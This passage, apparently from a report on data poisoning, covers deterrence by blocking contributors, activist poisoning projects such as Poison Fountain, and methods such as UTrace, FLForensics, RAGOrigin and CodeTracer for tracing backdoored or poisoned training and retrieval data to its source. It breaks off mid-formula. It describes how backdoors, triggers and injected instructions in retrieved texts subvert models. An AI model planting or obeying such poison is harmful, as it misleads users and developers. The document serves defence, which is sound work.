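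Evaders are rare among new accounts, so such a classifier could still flag many innocent people. The researchers warn moderators not to punish anyone on suspicion alone. The classifier might also do worse against poisoners who generate their text with a language model, because the text would show less of their own writing habits.

### What temporary blocks did on Wikipedia

Contributors who might change their ways differ from people set on causing harm. In *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) followed 6,026 Wikipedia editors after their first temporary block. Moderators had blocked them for personal attacks, harassment, disruptive editing or edit warring (repeatedly undoing one another's changes). The median block on Wikipedia lasts one day.

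The researchers wanted to study real members of the community, so they left out editors whose first block was for spam or vandalism. They also required at least a month of activity and eight comments before the block. The results therefore apply better to careless annotators than to determined poisoners.

Within six months of the first block, moderators had blocked 38.5% of the editors again, including 15.4% within the first week. In the same period, 30% of the editors stopped taking part in discussions, a third of them during the block. The paper's introduction gives a re-offence rate of only 18% for "established members", a group the researchers never define. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, since the departure rates in the introduction match those for the full sample. The 38.5% figure is safer to use because it covers all 6,026 editors.

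Neither re-offence rate measures how much misconduct the blocks deterred, because the study has no comparison group of similar offenders whom moderators left alone. The study also can't establish how many people left for good, because an editor who abandoned a blocked account and opened another would look like someone who had left.

After blocks of more than a day, 30% of editors left within a month, compared with 24% after shorter blocks. Re-offence rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. However, moderators chose how long each block would last. If they gave longer blocks to people who were more likely to offend again, that could hide a deterrent effect.

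On the gaming platform Roblox, by contrast, longer suspensions made players less likely to repeat their bad behaviour and had little effect on how much time they spent on the platform, according to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*. The study involved more than 700,000 players, Gameranx reports. First-time offenders received suspensions of an hour or a day, and repeat offenders received up to three days. Because the study varied the length of suspensions, it may be a better test of deterrence than the Wikipedia data. On the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, however, people posted more answers after a first temporary ban, and the quality of those answers was mixed, Purdue University reports.

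On Wikipedia, how editors viewed their block seemed to affect re-offending more than its length did. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil analysed what editors wrote to moderators while blocked. Those who apologised were less likely to re-offend, while those who challenged the moderators with direct questions were somewhat more likely to. Editors who used words like "unfair" or "unjust" also seemed more likely to re-offend, but this link was weaker and did not hold up when the researchers compared editors with similar experience and activity.

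Moderators shortened the blocks of about 15% of editors, and these editors were significantly more likely to reform. The median reduction was only 22 hours, which is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers suggest that a successful appeal persuades people that the system is fair. But moderators may have picked editors who would have behaved well anyway, since those who apologised were more likely to have their blocks shortened.

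Wikipedia's policy describes mistaken blocks as extremely rare. But if a developer's checks wrongly flag many contributors, more of the people who call their block unfair will be right. False blocks also weaken deterrence, because contributors who expect to lose their accounts eventually, however carefully they work, have less reason to follow the rules.

### Poisoners with a cause

Some people poison data as a protest, and exclusion may not be a penalty for them. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, supplies links that website owners can hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI developers, to an almost endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to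 the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems."

The prospect of a block does little to deter a website owner who wants to harm AI models. Such an owner probably has little wish to contribute to them, so they lose nothing by being excluded and the attempt is still worth making. Exclusion does defeat the attempt by keeping the poison out of the model, so developers have to rely on prevention against such owners.

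Other participants may have a narrower aim. *Discourse Poison Fountain* describes a plugin that adds the project's material to discussion forums. By default, the plugin also uses the site's robots.txt file to tell crawlers not to read the poisoned pages. Crawlers that obey will never collect the poison, so an owner who keeps this setting is targeting only crawlers that ignore instructions. A developer who stays away from those pages is doing as the owner asked. The request doesn't cover the rest of the forum, and the owner may or may not want a developer to drop the whole site.

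Supporters and critics of *Poison Fountain* disagree about its purpose. In a Hacker News discussion, one commenter took the poison to be a punishment for developers who use data without paying, while another replied that the project's site didn't give that impression. A third argued that making AI worse for a while would allow time for other action.

A developer's overreaction could help people who want that delay. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the wider movement's goal as feeding AI systems bad information until they become less useful. A developer who responds by excluding many honest websites may lose enough good data to help the movement toward that goal.

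The movement also has a Reddit forum, which AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) calls r/poison and a Reddit spokesperson calls r/poisonai. It opened in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Coordinated posts once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries often use pages retrieved when someone asks a question, so this incident doesn't show that the posts had reached any model's training data.

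A developer can easily leave out one forum, but its members can post elsewhere on Reddit. A threat to exclude the whole site would not be very convincing. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that AI companies will tolerate some poisoning because the rest of Reddit is so useful to them. Reddit has taken no action against the forum, which its spokesperson described as clearly satire.

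If Reddit closed the forum, its members might not carry on elsewhere. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) studied Reddit's closure of about 2,000 hateful forums in June 2020, which left the members' accounts open. The forums' most active members then wrote 10% more comments elsewhere on Reddit, but affected users' comments outside the closed forums contained about 20% fewer slurs. The researchers found no evidence that members had recreated the forums on the site. People who gather specifically to poison AI may be more persistent than people who pick up a forum's way of talking.

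Artists who alter their pictures with tools such as Nightshade may want to be excluded. Landymore describes software of this kind as a way for artists to ward off AI systems that copy their work. Artists with that aim get what they want when a developer stops collecting their pictures. If the developer excludes artists who poison their work but ignores those who only ask to be left out, the second group has a reason to start poisoning.

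## How can poisoned records be traced to the source that supplied them?

Tracing begins when a deployed model does something wrong and the developer suspects that poisoned records passed the integrity checks run before training. For example, a coding assistant might keep suggesting a line that turns off a program's security checks. The developer then has to find the training files that caused this, perhaps 20 among 80,000, and work out who supplied them.

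Developers usually study the model to find poisoned records, then identify the supplier mostly through bookkeeping. Researchers have worked far more on the first step. Of the methods below, only Camel, UTrace and FLForensics judge contributors directly. The others produce a list of suspect records, and a developer must look up where each one came from before blocking anyone. Even a correct answer identifies only the account or site that supplied the records, and an attacker may have hijacked that account or site or set it up to take the blame.

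### Forgetting records until the mistake disappears

*Poison Forensics*, which Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues published in 2022, describes a way to trace a model's mistake to the poisoned training records that caused it. The developer treats every training record as a suspect and clusters records that affect the model's parameters in similar ways. The developer then adjusts the model to approximately remove one cluster's influence. If the model still makes the mistake, that cluster probably didn't cause it, so the developer clears its records. The developer clusters the remaining suspects again and repeats the test until no more can be cleared, which leaves the suspected poison.

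A later method, Camel, applies a similar test to contributors. It makes the model forget each contributor's data in turn and checks whether the mistake goes away. This works well when one contributor supplied all the poison, but it can fail when several supplied copies of it. Suppose two accounts each submit the same 250 documents, and 250 are enough for the backdoor. If the model forgets either account's documents, the other's keep the trigger working, so the test clears both accounts. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in an idealised setting, even a test with perfect forgetting fails when two contributors hold copies of the same poison.

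Elimination can also flag too many clean records as poisoned. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, tested Poison Forensics on a set of photographs in which some categories were much more common than others. The attacker had labeled the poisoned images as a common category. Poison Forensics found all of them but also flagged 18.9% of the clean images. Only about a tenth of the images were poisoned, so most of the flagged images were clean.

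### Measuring each record's influence

Influence methods estimate how much each training record pushed the model towards the mistake. They use the gradients that drive training. A model's loss on a record measures how badly the model predicts that record. The gradient of the loss lists, for each of the model's parameters, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. A training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so the loss falls.

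If a record's gradient points the same way as the gradient for the mistake, training on that record also makes the mistake more likely. Pruthi and colleagues turned this into a score:

I(z, ẑ) = Σₜ ηₜ ⟨∇ℓ(θₜ; z), ∇ℓ(θₜ; ẑ)⟩

z is a training record, and ẑ is the input on which the model misbehaved, paired with the wrong output it gave. The developer saved the model at several checkpoints during training, and θₜ is the model's parameters at checkpoint t. The learning rate ηₜ sets the size of the training steps at that point. ℓ is the loss, and ∇ℓ is its gradient. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Σ adds the scores from all the checkpoints.

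In this example, the model has two parameters, a single checkpoint and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient for the mistake is (3, 4). The table shows scores for three invented records.

| Record | Gradient | Inner product | Influence score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Honest but unusual | (5, 0) | 15 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Honest and unrelated | (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

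The poisoned record's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the mistake's, but the unusual honest record scores three times as high because its gradient is five times as long. Hammoudeh and Lowd corrected for this in 2022 by dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients. The result, the cosine similarity, depends only on direction and ranks the poisoned record first. The correction matters for backdoor records because a model often learns them very well, which leaves them with a low loss and usually a short gradient.

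At a given checkpoint, a record's score doesn't depend on how many copies of it are in the training data. Two accounts that submit the same poisoned record therefore both get high scores, whereas the forgetting test would clear them both.

### Combining the scores of a contributor's records

Rose and colleagues' method, UTrace, turns these scores into one score per contributor. They designed it for projects in which contributors, such as hospitals or banks, split their data into scrambled shares and send them to several servers. The servers can train a model together, but none of them can read the data. UTrace reports only the contributors' scores because revealing a score for every record could expose private information.

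UTrace rates each data owner by averaging only the k highest scores among the owner's records, because averaging all of them can hide a small number of poisoned records. Suppose an owner has 5,000 records, five of which are poisoned and score 0.9, while the rest average zero. The average across all the records is 0.0009, which is hard to tell from an honest owner's. If k is 32 and the owner's next 27 records score 0.2 by chance, the UTrace average is 0.31. An honest owner whose best 32 records all score 0.2 would get 0.2.

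The best k depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Rose and colleagues found that a k of 32 worked well for several attacks and that values below 16 worked less well. Taking the highest scores could disadvantage large contributors, because a contributor with 100,000 honest records has more chances of a high score than one with 1,000.

At each checkpoint during training, the servers save the model's parameters, the learning rate and a shortened gradient for every record. They shorten the gradients by using only the last layer or two of the network and multiplying the result by a random matrix, which they also keep. The shortened gradients take up much less space but roughly preserve the inner products between the originals. Tracing is then still possible after the owners delete their data.

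Most experiments had ten data owners, including one to four malicious ones. The researchers randomly divided the poison among the malicious owners. They set the threshold for accusing an owner from ordinary mistakes made by unpoisoned models, at a level that only 0.1% of owners would exceed. The table shows the share of malicious owners that UTrace and a forgetting test like Camel's caught on CIFAR-10.

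| Attack | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four | Forgetting test, one | Forgetting test, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger patch with false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger patch with noisy false labels | 99.5% | 95.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| False labels on one group of similar images | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Slightly altered images with true labels, one target image | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
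| Slightly altered images with true labels, hidden trigger | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

In these tests, UTrace falsely accused at most 0.1% of honest owners, compared with up to 2.5% for the forgetting test. Rose and colleagues designed the noisy labels to defeat the forgetting test, so the noisy-label row shows that test at its worst. UTrace also did better on some attacks on text and malware classifiers. In one text test, it caught 81% of malicious owners, while the forgetting test caught 5%.

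Spreading the poison over more owners helps the attacker in most rows, and neither method works well when the attacker slightly alters images without changing their labels. The ranking can still be useful when no owner exceeds the threshold. With four malicious owners and one target image, UTrace flagged none of them, but the owner it ranked highest was malicious every time. However, some owner will rank highest even when all of them are honest, so the ranking can only suggest whom to investigate first.

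Every owner in these tests had a similar mix of images, so the results don't show how UTrace would treat an honest owner whose data differ from the rest, such as a children's hospital.

### Federated learning with uneven data

FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues developed for federated learning, deals with such differences directly by scoring participants' updates instead of their records. It uses the same inner product, with the update in place of the record's gradient and a minus sign because an update is already a step that reduces the loss. The server doesn't need to combine record scores, since each update comes from training on the participant's own data. It adds up the participant's scores from the checkpoints in which the participant took part.

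An honest contributor can also get a high score. Suppose the backdoor makes a skin-disease model answer "melanoma" whenever a photograph contains a small sticker. A specialist melanoma clinic may score highly because its honest updates also make the model more likely to answer "melanoma". To tell the clinic from the attacker, the server calculates a second score for an image of random noise labelled "melanoma". The clinic scores highly on both images because its updates make that answer more likely in general, while the attacker scores highly only on the photograph with the sticker.

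FLForensics then groups participants with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average first score is positive. For each of these, it divides the average second score by the average first score. It flags a group as a source of poisoned records if its ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining groups combined.

The researchers tested FLForensics on four image datasets and one of Twitter posts. Most tests had 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. Two of the three attacks used a trigger, and the third used false labels on unusual inputs. With the first score alone, the method usually flagged 10% to 16% of honest participants as malicious. Adding the second score reduced that share to zero in most tests and to 3.8% at worst. FLForensics identified every attacker in 13 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack. In the other two, it missed two of 20 attackers and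 one of eight.

The method also worked against large groups of attackers. When 40 of the 100 participants were malicious, it missed two and flagged no honest participants. Making the participants' data more uneven reduced detection more. At the highest level of unevenness tested, the method missed three of 20 attackers but still flagged no honest participants.

The attackers could hide better by poisoning only some of their updates. When each attacker poisoned an update with a probability of 20%, FLForensics missed 35% of the attackers, but the trigger worked only 20% of the time. Jia and colleagues see this as a dilemma for attackers, who must greatly weaken the attack to stay hidden. Even a weak trigger may be worth planting, though.

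More worryingly, if any group has a positive first score, FLForensics will accuse someone even when there was no poison, because at least one group always has a ratio no higher than the combined ratio. In one test, the attackers' trigger was so small that the backdoor hardly ever worked. FLForensics missed all 20 attackers and accused ten of the 80 honest participants. The server therefore has to establish that poison caused the mistake before it uses FLForensics. Jia and colleagues propose comparing each suspicious group's two scores. If they are similar in every group, the mistake was probably an ordinary one. This check correctly classified 48 of 50 mistakes caused by poison and 49 of 50 ordinary ones.

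Tracing poisoned records with FLForensics requires the server to keep the shared model and every participant's update from selected training rounds. In the researchers' tests, saving one round in ten took between 3 and 22 gigabytes. This data would not be available in a system that combines the updates before the server can see them individually. The saved updates also create a privacy risk if someone later breaks into the server.

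### Tracing texts that a model looks up

Some language models search a database for relevant texts before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can poison these texts instead of the training data. The developer must similarly find the texts that caused a wrong answer, but removing them is much easier than dealing with poisoned training records because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model.

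In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced RAGForensics, which starts from a question and a wrong answer reported by a user. It retrieves the five texts most relevant to the question and uses a language model to check whether each one is meant to induce that answer, true or not. It removes any flagged texts and retrieves five more from what is left, stopping when it has found enough unflagged texts.

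The researchers tested RAGForensics on three attacks and three databases of texts from Wikipedia or the web. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones it examined. It can also help identify ordinary errors, because if the system gives the same wrong answer after the flagged texts are removed, poison probably wasn't the cause.

Those attacks all tried to plant a particular false answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, tested four attacks that instead make the system refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed between 54% and 87% of the poisoned texts in tests on two databases. The researchers attribute this to instructions inside those texts, which misled the language model judging them.

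Their replacement, RAGOrigin, depends less on how a language model rates a text. It ranks the database by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into groups of five. Starting at the top, it has the language model answer the question using one group at a time, and it stops when half the groups tried so far have failed to produce the wrong answer. This leaves a shortlist of at most a few dozen texts.

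RAGOrigin then gives every text on the shortlist three scores. These measure the text's similarity to the question, how well a language model can predict the question after reading the text, and how likely the model is to give the wrong answer when given only that text. RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, averages them and splits the texts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster. The texts in the high-scoring cluster are the suspected poison.

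Across nine attacks and five databases, RAGOrigin missed at most about 1% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most about 3% of the harmless texts on its shortlists. Each trace took around two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on a database of 16.7 million texts. Like RAGForensics, RAGOrigin identifies only the texts, so the developer still has to find out who wrote them.

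### Tracing code without saved gradients

Developers of large code-completion models typically don't keep the gradients that influence methods need. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeTracer, which needs only the fine-tuning files and an example of the unsafe code the model suggested.

A language model first writes a structured description of what the unsafe code does, why it is dangerous and how an attacker might disguise it. CodeTracer then searches the fine-tuning files for similar code. It compares the unsafe code with each function separately, because a few malicious lines in a long file would barely affect a comparison with the whole file. The language model then reads the 500 closest files and judges whether each contains the same unsafe behaviour.

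In the main tests, the researchers mixed poisoned files with 80,000 clean Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most attacks used 20 poisoned files, and one used 140. The poisoned files taught the model to make one of three dangerous suggestions, such as turning off the check that a program is connected to the right website. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files it flagged reduced the attacks' success rate from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%.

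CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files each time. This is less than 0.1% of the clean files, but in the attacks with 20 poisoned files, only 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned. Some of the clean files it flagged may contain careless code, since honest programmers also turn off security checks.

Deleting 72 clean files from 80,000 does little harm, but blocking contributors based on the same list could do much more. If every clean file came from a different programmer, blocking anyone with a flagged file would wrongly block up to 72 programmers over one reported suggestion. The developer could require several flagged files from the same account before acting. That would protect most honest programmers and catch an attacker who uploaded all 20 files from one account, but it would miss an attacker who used 20 accounts.

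Older tracing methods did badly in the same tests. Poison Forensics missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files, and RAGOrigin missed between 46% and 94%, although it had been very accurate on retrieved texts. Developers therefore can't assume that a method will have the same error rates on another kind of system.

### What the developer must know and keep

All these methods start with a known example of misbehaviour, so they can't trace a backdoor if nobody has triggered it or nobody noticed when it was triggered. They also need a specific mistake to explain. FLForensics and RAGForensics both fail against attacks that cause random mistakes, because no particular wrong output connects the mistake to the poison.

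The example of the model's mistake usually comes from a user, and the researchers generally assume the user is honest. But someone could invent a report to get a contributor into trouble. Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review reports before tracing starts. Reproducing the mistake on the deployed model would also help.

Tracing also requires the developer to have kept the right materials. RAGForensics and CodeTracer need the texts or files themselves. UTrace can work without the original data, but only if the servers saved gradients during training. FLForensics needs the participants' individual updates. Reconstructing these materials after an attack may be impossible, particularly if contributors have left or deleted their data.

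Finally, the developer needs a reliable log of who supplied each record. UTrace and FLForensics already link every gradient or update to a known participant. In other systems, someone has to give each record an identifier and keep it attached through cleaning, splitting and shuffling. The log should include the account or web address that supplied the data, the date of collection and a hash of the original file. The developer also needs to know which training runs used the data.

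Removing duplicates can break this chain. Suppose the same poisoned page appears on 40 websites, and the developer keeps one copy and that copy's web address. Tracing will then lead only to that site, which may have copied the page innocently. The developer can avoid this by deleting the extra copies of the text but keeping all 40 addresses and dates.

A source record traces data back only to the party that handed it over. A developer who buys annotations may know which vendor delivered a poisoned batch but not which worker wrote it. Unless the vendor supplies worker identifiers and keeps its own records, the developer can act only against the whole vendor or against nobody.

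### How far tracing has scaled

None of the experiments with UTrace, FLForensics, RAGForensics, RAGOrigin or CodeTracer traced poison in the pretraining data of a large language model. The image tests used small networks and tens of thousands of pictures. The largest test on training data was CodeTracer's, which used eight million clean files for fine-tuning. It missed at most 2% of the poisoned files, and the number of poisoned files was held constant. RAGOrigin was tested on 16.7 million texts, but these were in a database that the model consulted, not in its training data.

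Saving gradients at pretraining scale would require a lot of computing, which may be a bigger obstacle than storage. Suppose a developer has a billion documents and saves 1,000 numbers for each of them at ten checkpoints, using four bytes per number. The total would be 40 terabytes, which a large company could easily store. But the developer would also have to run every document through the model ten extra times. Rose and colleagues estimate that calculating gradients for only the last layers takes about as much computing as one such run, and a run takes roughly a third of the computing needed to train on the document. Ten runs would therefore take more than three times as much computing as training on the data once. It is also unclear whether such short gradients would be informative enough for a large language model.

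Storage is a bigger problem for FLForensics. One complete update to a model with 13 billion parameters takes 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving the updates of 100 participants at 150 checkpoints would take 390 terabytes. Participants who trained only a small part of the model would send much smaller updates.

Searching for text similar to the model's bad output, as CodeTracer does, looks more practical because the developer can index the documents once and reuse the index for every report of misbehaviour. This works only if the poisoned records resemble that output. They are likely to when the attacker teaches a model to suggest a particular command, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The gibberish in Souly and colleagues' backdoor was random, so a similarity search would find little. Searching for the trigger phrase would work much better, if the developer could tell which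 words in the prompt had set off the backdoor.

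## When does the evidence point to the wrong party?

Even when a record is traced correctly, the hospital, website or account it came from may be innocent. The source may have passed on a record that someone else had altered, it may have lost control of its account, or a rival may have planted the record to get the source blocked.

### Honest carriers

Anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures there that an image dataset links to, as the NSA guidance warned. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten datasets and found that between 0.29% and 6.48% of the data in each was on expired domains. The oldest datasets were the most exposed. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in any of them.

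Even smaller shares can matter. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a dataset of about 400 million. In 60% of cases, this made the trained model misclassify a picture they had chosen.

Wikipedia can also supply poisoned data through no fault of its own. When its volunteers undo a bad edit, they do so within five minutes about half the time and within a day about 90% of the time. But developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the site, which include any bad edits present at the time. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed vandalism could have reached 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, and from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles in other editions, depending on the language. They consider such high rates unlikely in practice, because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and bans abusive IP addresses.

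The researchers also checked whether anyone had already bought expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million images, for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and found three that seemed to match. One belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. The other two still had their original owners; their domain records had lapsed, and the image files differed only because they had been re-encoded. Blocking any of the three for poisoning would have been a mistake, although the advertisements were useless as training data.

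Publishers have since made the attack harder. Six of the ten datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, and Carlini and colleagues added an option to check these hashes to the most popular download tool, but three datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper had no hashes. The researchers also warned Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and suggested capturing articles in random order or holding back each snapshot until volunteers had time to correct it.

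Checking hashes also rejects many harmless images. When the researchers downloaded Conceptual Captions again in 2023, 2.9 million of the original images were still online, but 1.8 million of those had changed since 2018. A developer who treated every mismatch as evidence of poisoning would suspect the owners of most of the remaining images.

The table shows what different blocks would do in these two situations.

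| What the developer blocks | Picture on a domain that changed hands | Article captured while vandalised |
|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset or platform | Loses millions of honest pictures | Loses every article |
| The domain | Stops the new owner's pictures, but also loses the old owner's if the developer discards stored copies | Loses every article in that language or on the whole site |
| The account | Usually impossible, because the picture has no contributor account | Stops the vandal's later edits but leaves the captured text in place |
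| The affected version | Removes the replacement pictures and keeps earlier copies | Removes one version of one article |

Blocking Wikipedia could remove a large share of a developer's training data. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, though only 1.5% of the Pile, a larger and more varied dataset. The block also might not keep the text out. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, notes that the encyclopedia's text reaches models through official snapshots and, perhaps more often, inside larger datasets such as Common Crawl. The developer would have to find and remove those copies too.

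Before blocking an account, the developer must identify the right one. The dataset *structured wikipedia* includes an editor's name with each article. In one record, that editor's comment is "lang fix", which suggests a small correction to an article that others had written. If a vandal had inserted poison earlier, blocking the named editor would punish someone who had only tidied the page. The developer needs the article's full edit history to find out who added the text.

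A domain block should also have an expiry date, because the owner responsible may give up the domain. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes a check of 50 websites from old collections of scam and spam messages, nearly all of which were harmless when checked. A permanent block on such domains would mostly affect people who had nothing to do with the scams.

### Compromised contributors

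Some contributors lose control of what is posted under their names. This happened to members of PhysicsForums, a science discussion site, though apparently nobody was trying to poison a model. According to Hall of Dreams' *PhysicsForums and the Dead Internet Theory*, the site contained an estimated 115,000 posts written by language models. Someone had backdated them and attributed them to at least 110 real accounts. One account had 74 posts in a 2019 archive and 2,891 later.

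In *Official Response to "Allegations of AI misuse in PF"*, the forum's founder, Greg Bernhardt, took sole responsibility and admitted using real accounts. He believed the accounts belonged to old spammers but could not be certain.

A developer who blocked the 110 accounts would be blaming people who had not written the posts and probably didn't know about them. Blocking the whole forum would discard a much larger amount of honest writing, since the added posts made up only 1.6% of the total. A developer could instead use the forum's post numbers to find and remove only the added posts. Each new post normally gets a higher number than the previous one, so a high number on a post with an old date suggests backdating. Hall of Dreams found the posts this way, after excluding an archive that the forum had legitimately imported from another site.

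Attackers also break into legitimate websites. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, examined 1.52 million domains that security scanners had flagged for abuse such as phishing. They classified 10.7% as legitimate sites that attackers had compromised. This estimate is rough because they classified nearly all of those sites as compromised only because they were at least three years old. The share could be higher among sites in a training set, because half of the domains that attackers had registered themselves were no more than 60 days old when first detected, so many would be too new to appear in an older dataset.

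Tampering can also happen before a contributor sees the data. Suppose an attacker alters the software in a hospital's scanner so that it adds a faint mark to some images. The hospital signs the images and sends them in good faith, and its signature is valid. If the marks appear only in images from one machine, the developer can stop accepting that machine's scans and keep the rest of the hospital's data.

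A data vendor may resell a poisoned dataset without knowing it. Carlini and colleagues found that two smaller image datasets, the Public Multimodal Dataset and LAION-Aesthetics, consisted almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. Poison in the larger collection could therefore reach a developer through several suppliers. Comparing the vendor's copy with the original helps locate the tampering. If the poisoned record is identical in both, the vendor probably just passed it on. If only the vendor's copy contains the poison, someone altered the record at the vendor or between the vendor and the developer.

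A trusted supplier can also change owners. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) cites a report that someone bought 30 WordPress plugins (website add-ons) and planted a backdoor, meaning hidden access to a computer, in all of them. A data vendor could be sold in the same way, and its good record under the previous owner would be weak evidence about the new one. Misconduct by the new owner would also be no reason to distrust everything delivered before the sale.

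### Framing

Framing means making an honest source look responsible for poisoning so that the developer will block it. A data vendor might do this to a competitor. Someone who wants to harm the developer might do it to make the developer throw away good data.

Much of the relevant research concerns reputation systems, in which participants rate one another. *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (2021) defines bad-mouthing as giving an honest user negative feedback regardless of how that user behaved. An attacker can do this under many forged identities, so a developer can't assume that twenty complaints come from twenty people.

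In networks where users pass pieces of video to each other, a single liar has little effect on an honest user's reputation, but a group working together can lower it (*A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks*, 2014). The paper proposes giving less weight to second-hand reports. A developer can do the same by treating a report as a reason to investigate and blocking a contributor only on evidence it has reproduced itself. This matters most when the report comes from a rival, because competitors for the same resources have no incentive to give honest recommendations (*On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World*, 2021).

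Restricting who can report also helps. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) concludes that bad-mouthing can't be completely prevented, but a system can make it more expensive by accepting ratings only from people who have, for example, bought the product. Similarly, a developer could require anyone who reports a bad answer to identify a logged conversation in which the model gave it.

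*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) describes a system in which a client's first false complaint exposes the client as malicious, on the reasoning that honest clients never complain after good service. Punishing such clients might deter false complaints, but only if the service provider knows that the service was good and clients can't easily change identities.

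The argument becomes much weaker if honest people make mistakes. Malicious reporters, like poisoners, may be rare. If 2% of reporters are malicious and always accuse an innocent source, and 5% of the others do so by mistake, only 29% of the accusers will be malicious. Unlike the service provider, the developer also doesn't know whether the accused source is innocent.

*A Survey on Reputation and Trust-Based Systems for Wireless Communication Networks* (2010) warns that punishing reports that seem inaccurate could hurt honest participants and discourage others from reporting. In the systems it describes, the network judges a report by how well it agrees with what other participants believe, because nobody can prove what the accused device did. The first person to report a real backdoor could therefore be mistaken for a liar.

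Planted records are harder to deal with than false reports, because the developer finds real poison in data that came from the accused source. If the poison appears only in a newspaper's comment section, for instance, the developer has little reason to blame the newspaper. The developer should also ask who would gain if the source were blocked.

Strict blocking rules make it easier to frame a source. If two flagged records are enough to block a source, an attacker needs to plant only two. A rule that also considers how the records entered the source's data would be harder to exploit.

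### How privacy can hide the culprit

Model updates can reveal information about the data behind them, so some federated learning systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the combined update. Suppose three hospitals want to send the updates 2, 3 and 10. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the secret numbers are 40, 15 and 7, the server might receive 57, −30 and −12. These add up to 15, the correct total, but the server can't tell that the third hospital's update was unusually large.

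*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) notes that this also prevents the server from inspecting a suspicious update. One method it cites, FedGT, uses group testing to look for malicious participants. Group testing generally means checking overlapping groups for a member whose presence would explain the bad results. If the group with hospitals A and B produces a bad update, and so does the group with A and C, but the group with B and C doesn't, then A is the main suspect. Smaller groups make it easier to find the culprit but reveal more about each hospital.

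*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a defence that evaluates only the combined model. Participants test this model on their own data, and the server uses the results to update the reputations of everyone who took part in the previous round. An honest hospital can therefore lose reputation for sharing a round with an attacker. A single bad round is weak evidence against anyone, but over many rounds the attacker should be present for more of the bad results.

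Anonymous participation also makes it harder to identify the party at fault. A hospital may not want others to know when it joined a training round, since even that could be sensitive. It can use an anonymous credential to prove that it is a registered participant without revealing which one. But if the system rejects five anonymous updates, the server can't tell whether five hospitals each made a mistake or one hospital submitted all five.

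### Identifying a participant after repeated faults

*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) describes a protocol that can link an anonymous participant's faults and eventually reveal its identity. Participants that commit no faults stay anonymous.

Each participant has a credential containing a secret number, u. The protocol uses a kind of arithmetic in which calculating gᵘ from u is easy but working out u from gᵘ is infeasible. Every round has its own public value, ĝ, and the participant submits its update under the pseudonym ĝᵘ. Two submissions from the same participant in one round have the same pseudonym, so the servers can spot duplicates. The pseudonym changes in the next round, so nobody can use it to follow the participant over time.

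In VeilFL, each participant splits its update between two servers. Together the servers check that the update's length, a measure of its overall size, is within an agreed limit, but neither sees the whole update. VeilFL recognises only two faults: sending more than one submission in a round and failing the length check. Both servers must sign a record of the fault before anyone can trace it.

Each submission also contains an encrypted copy of gᵘ, made up of two values:

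R = gʳ and S = gᵘYʳ

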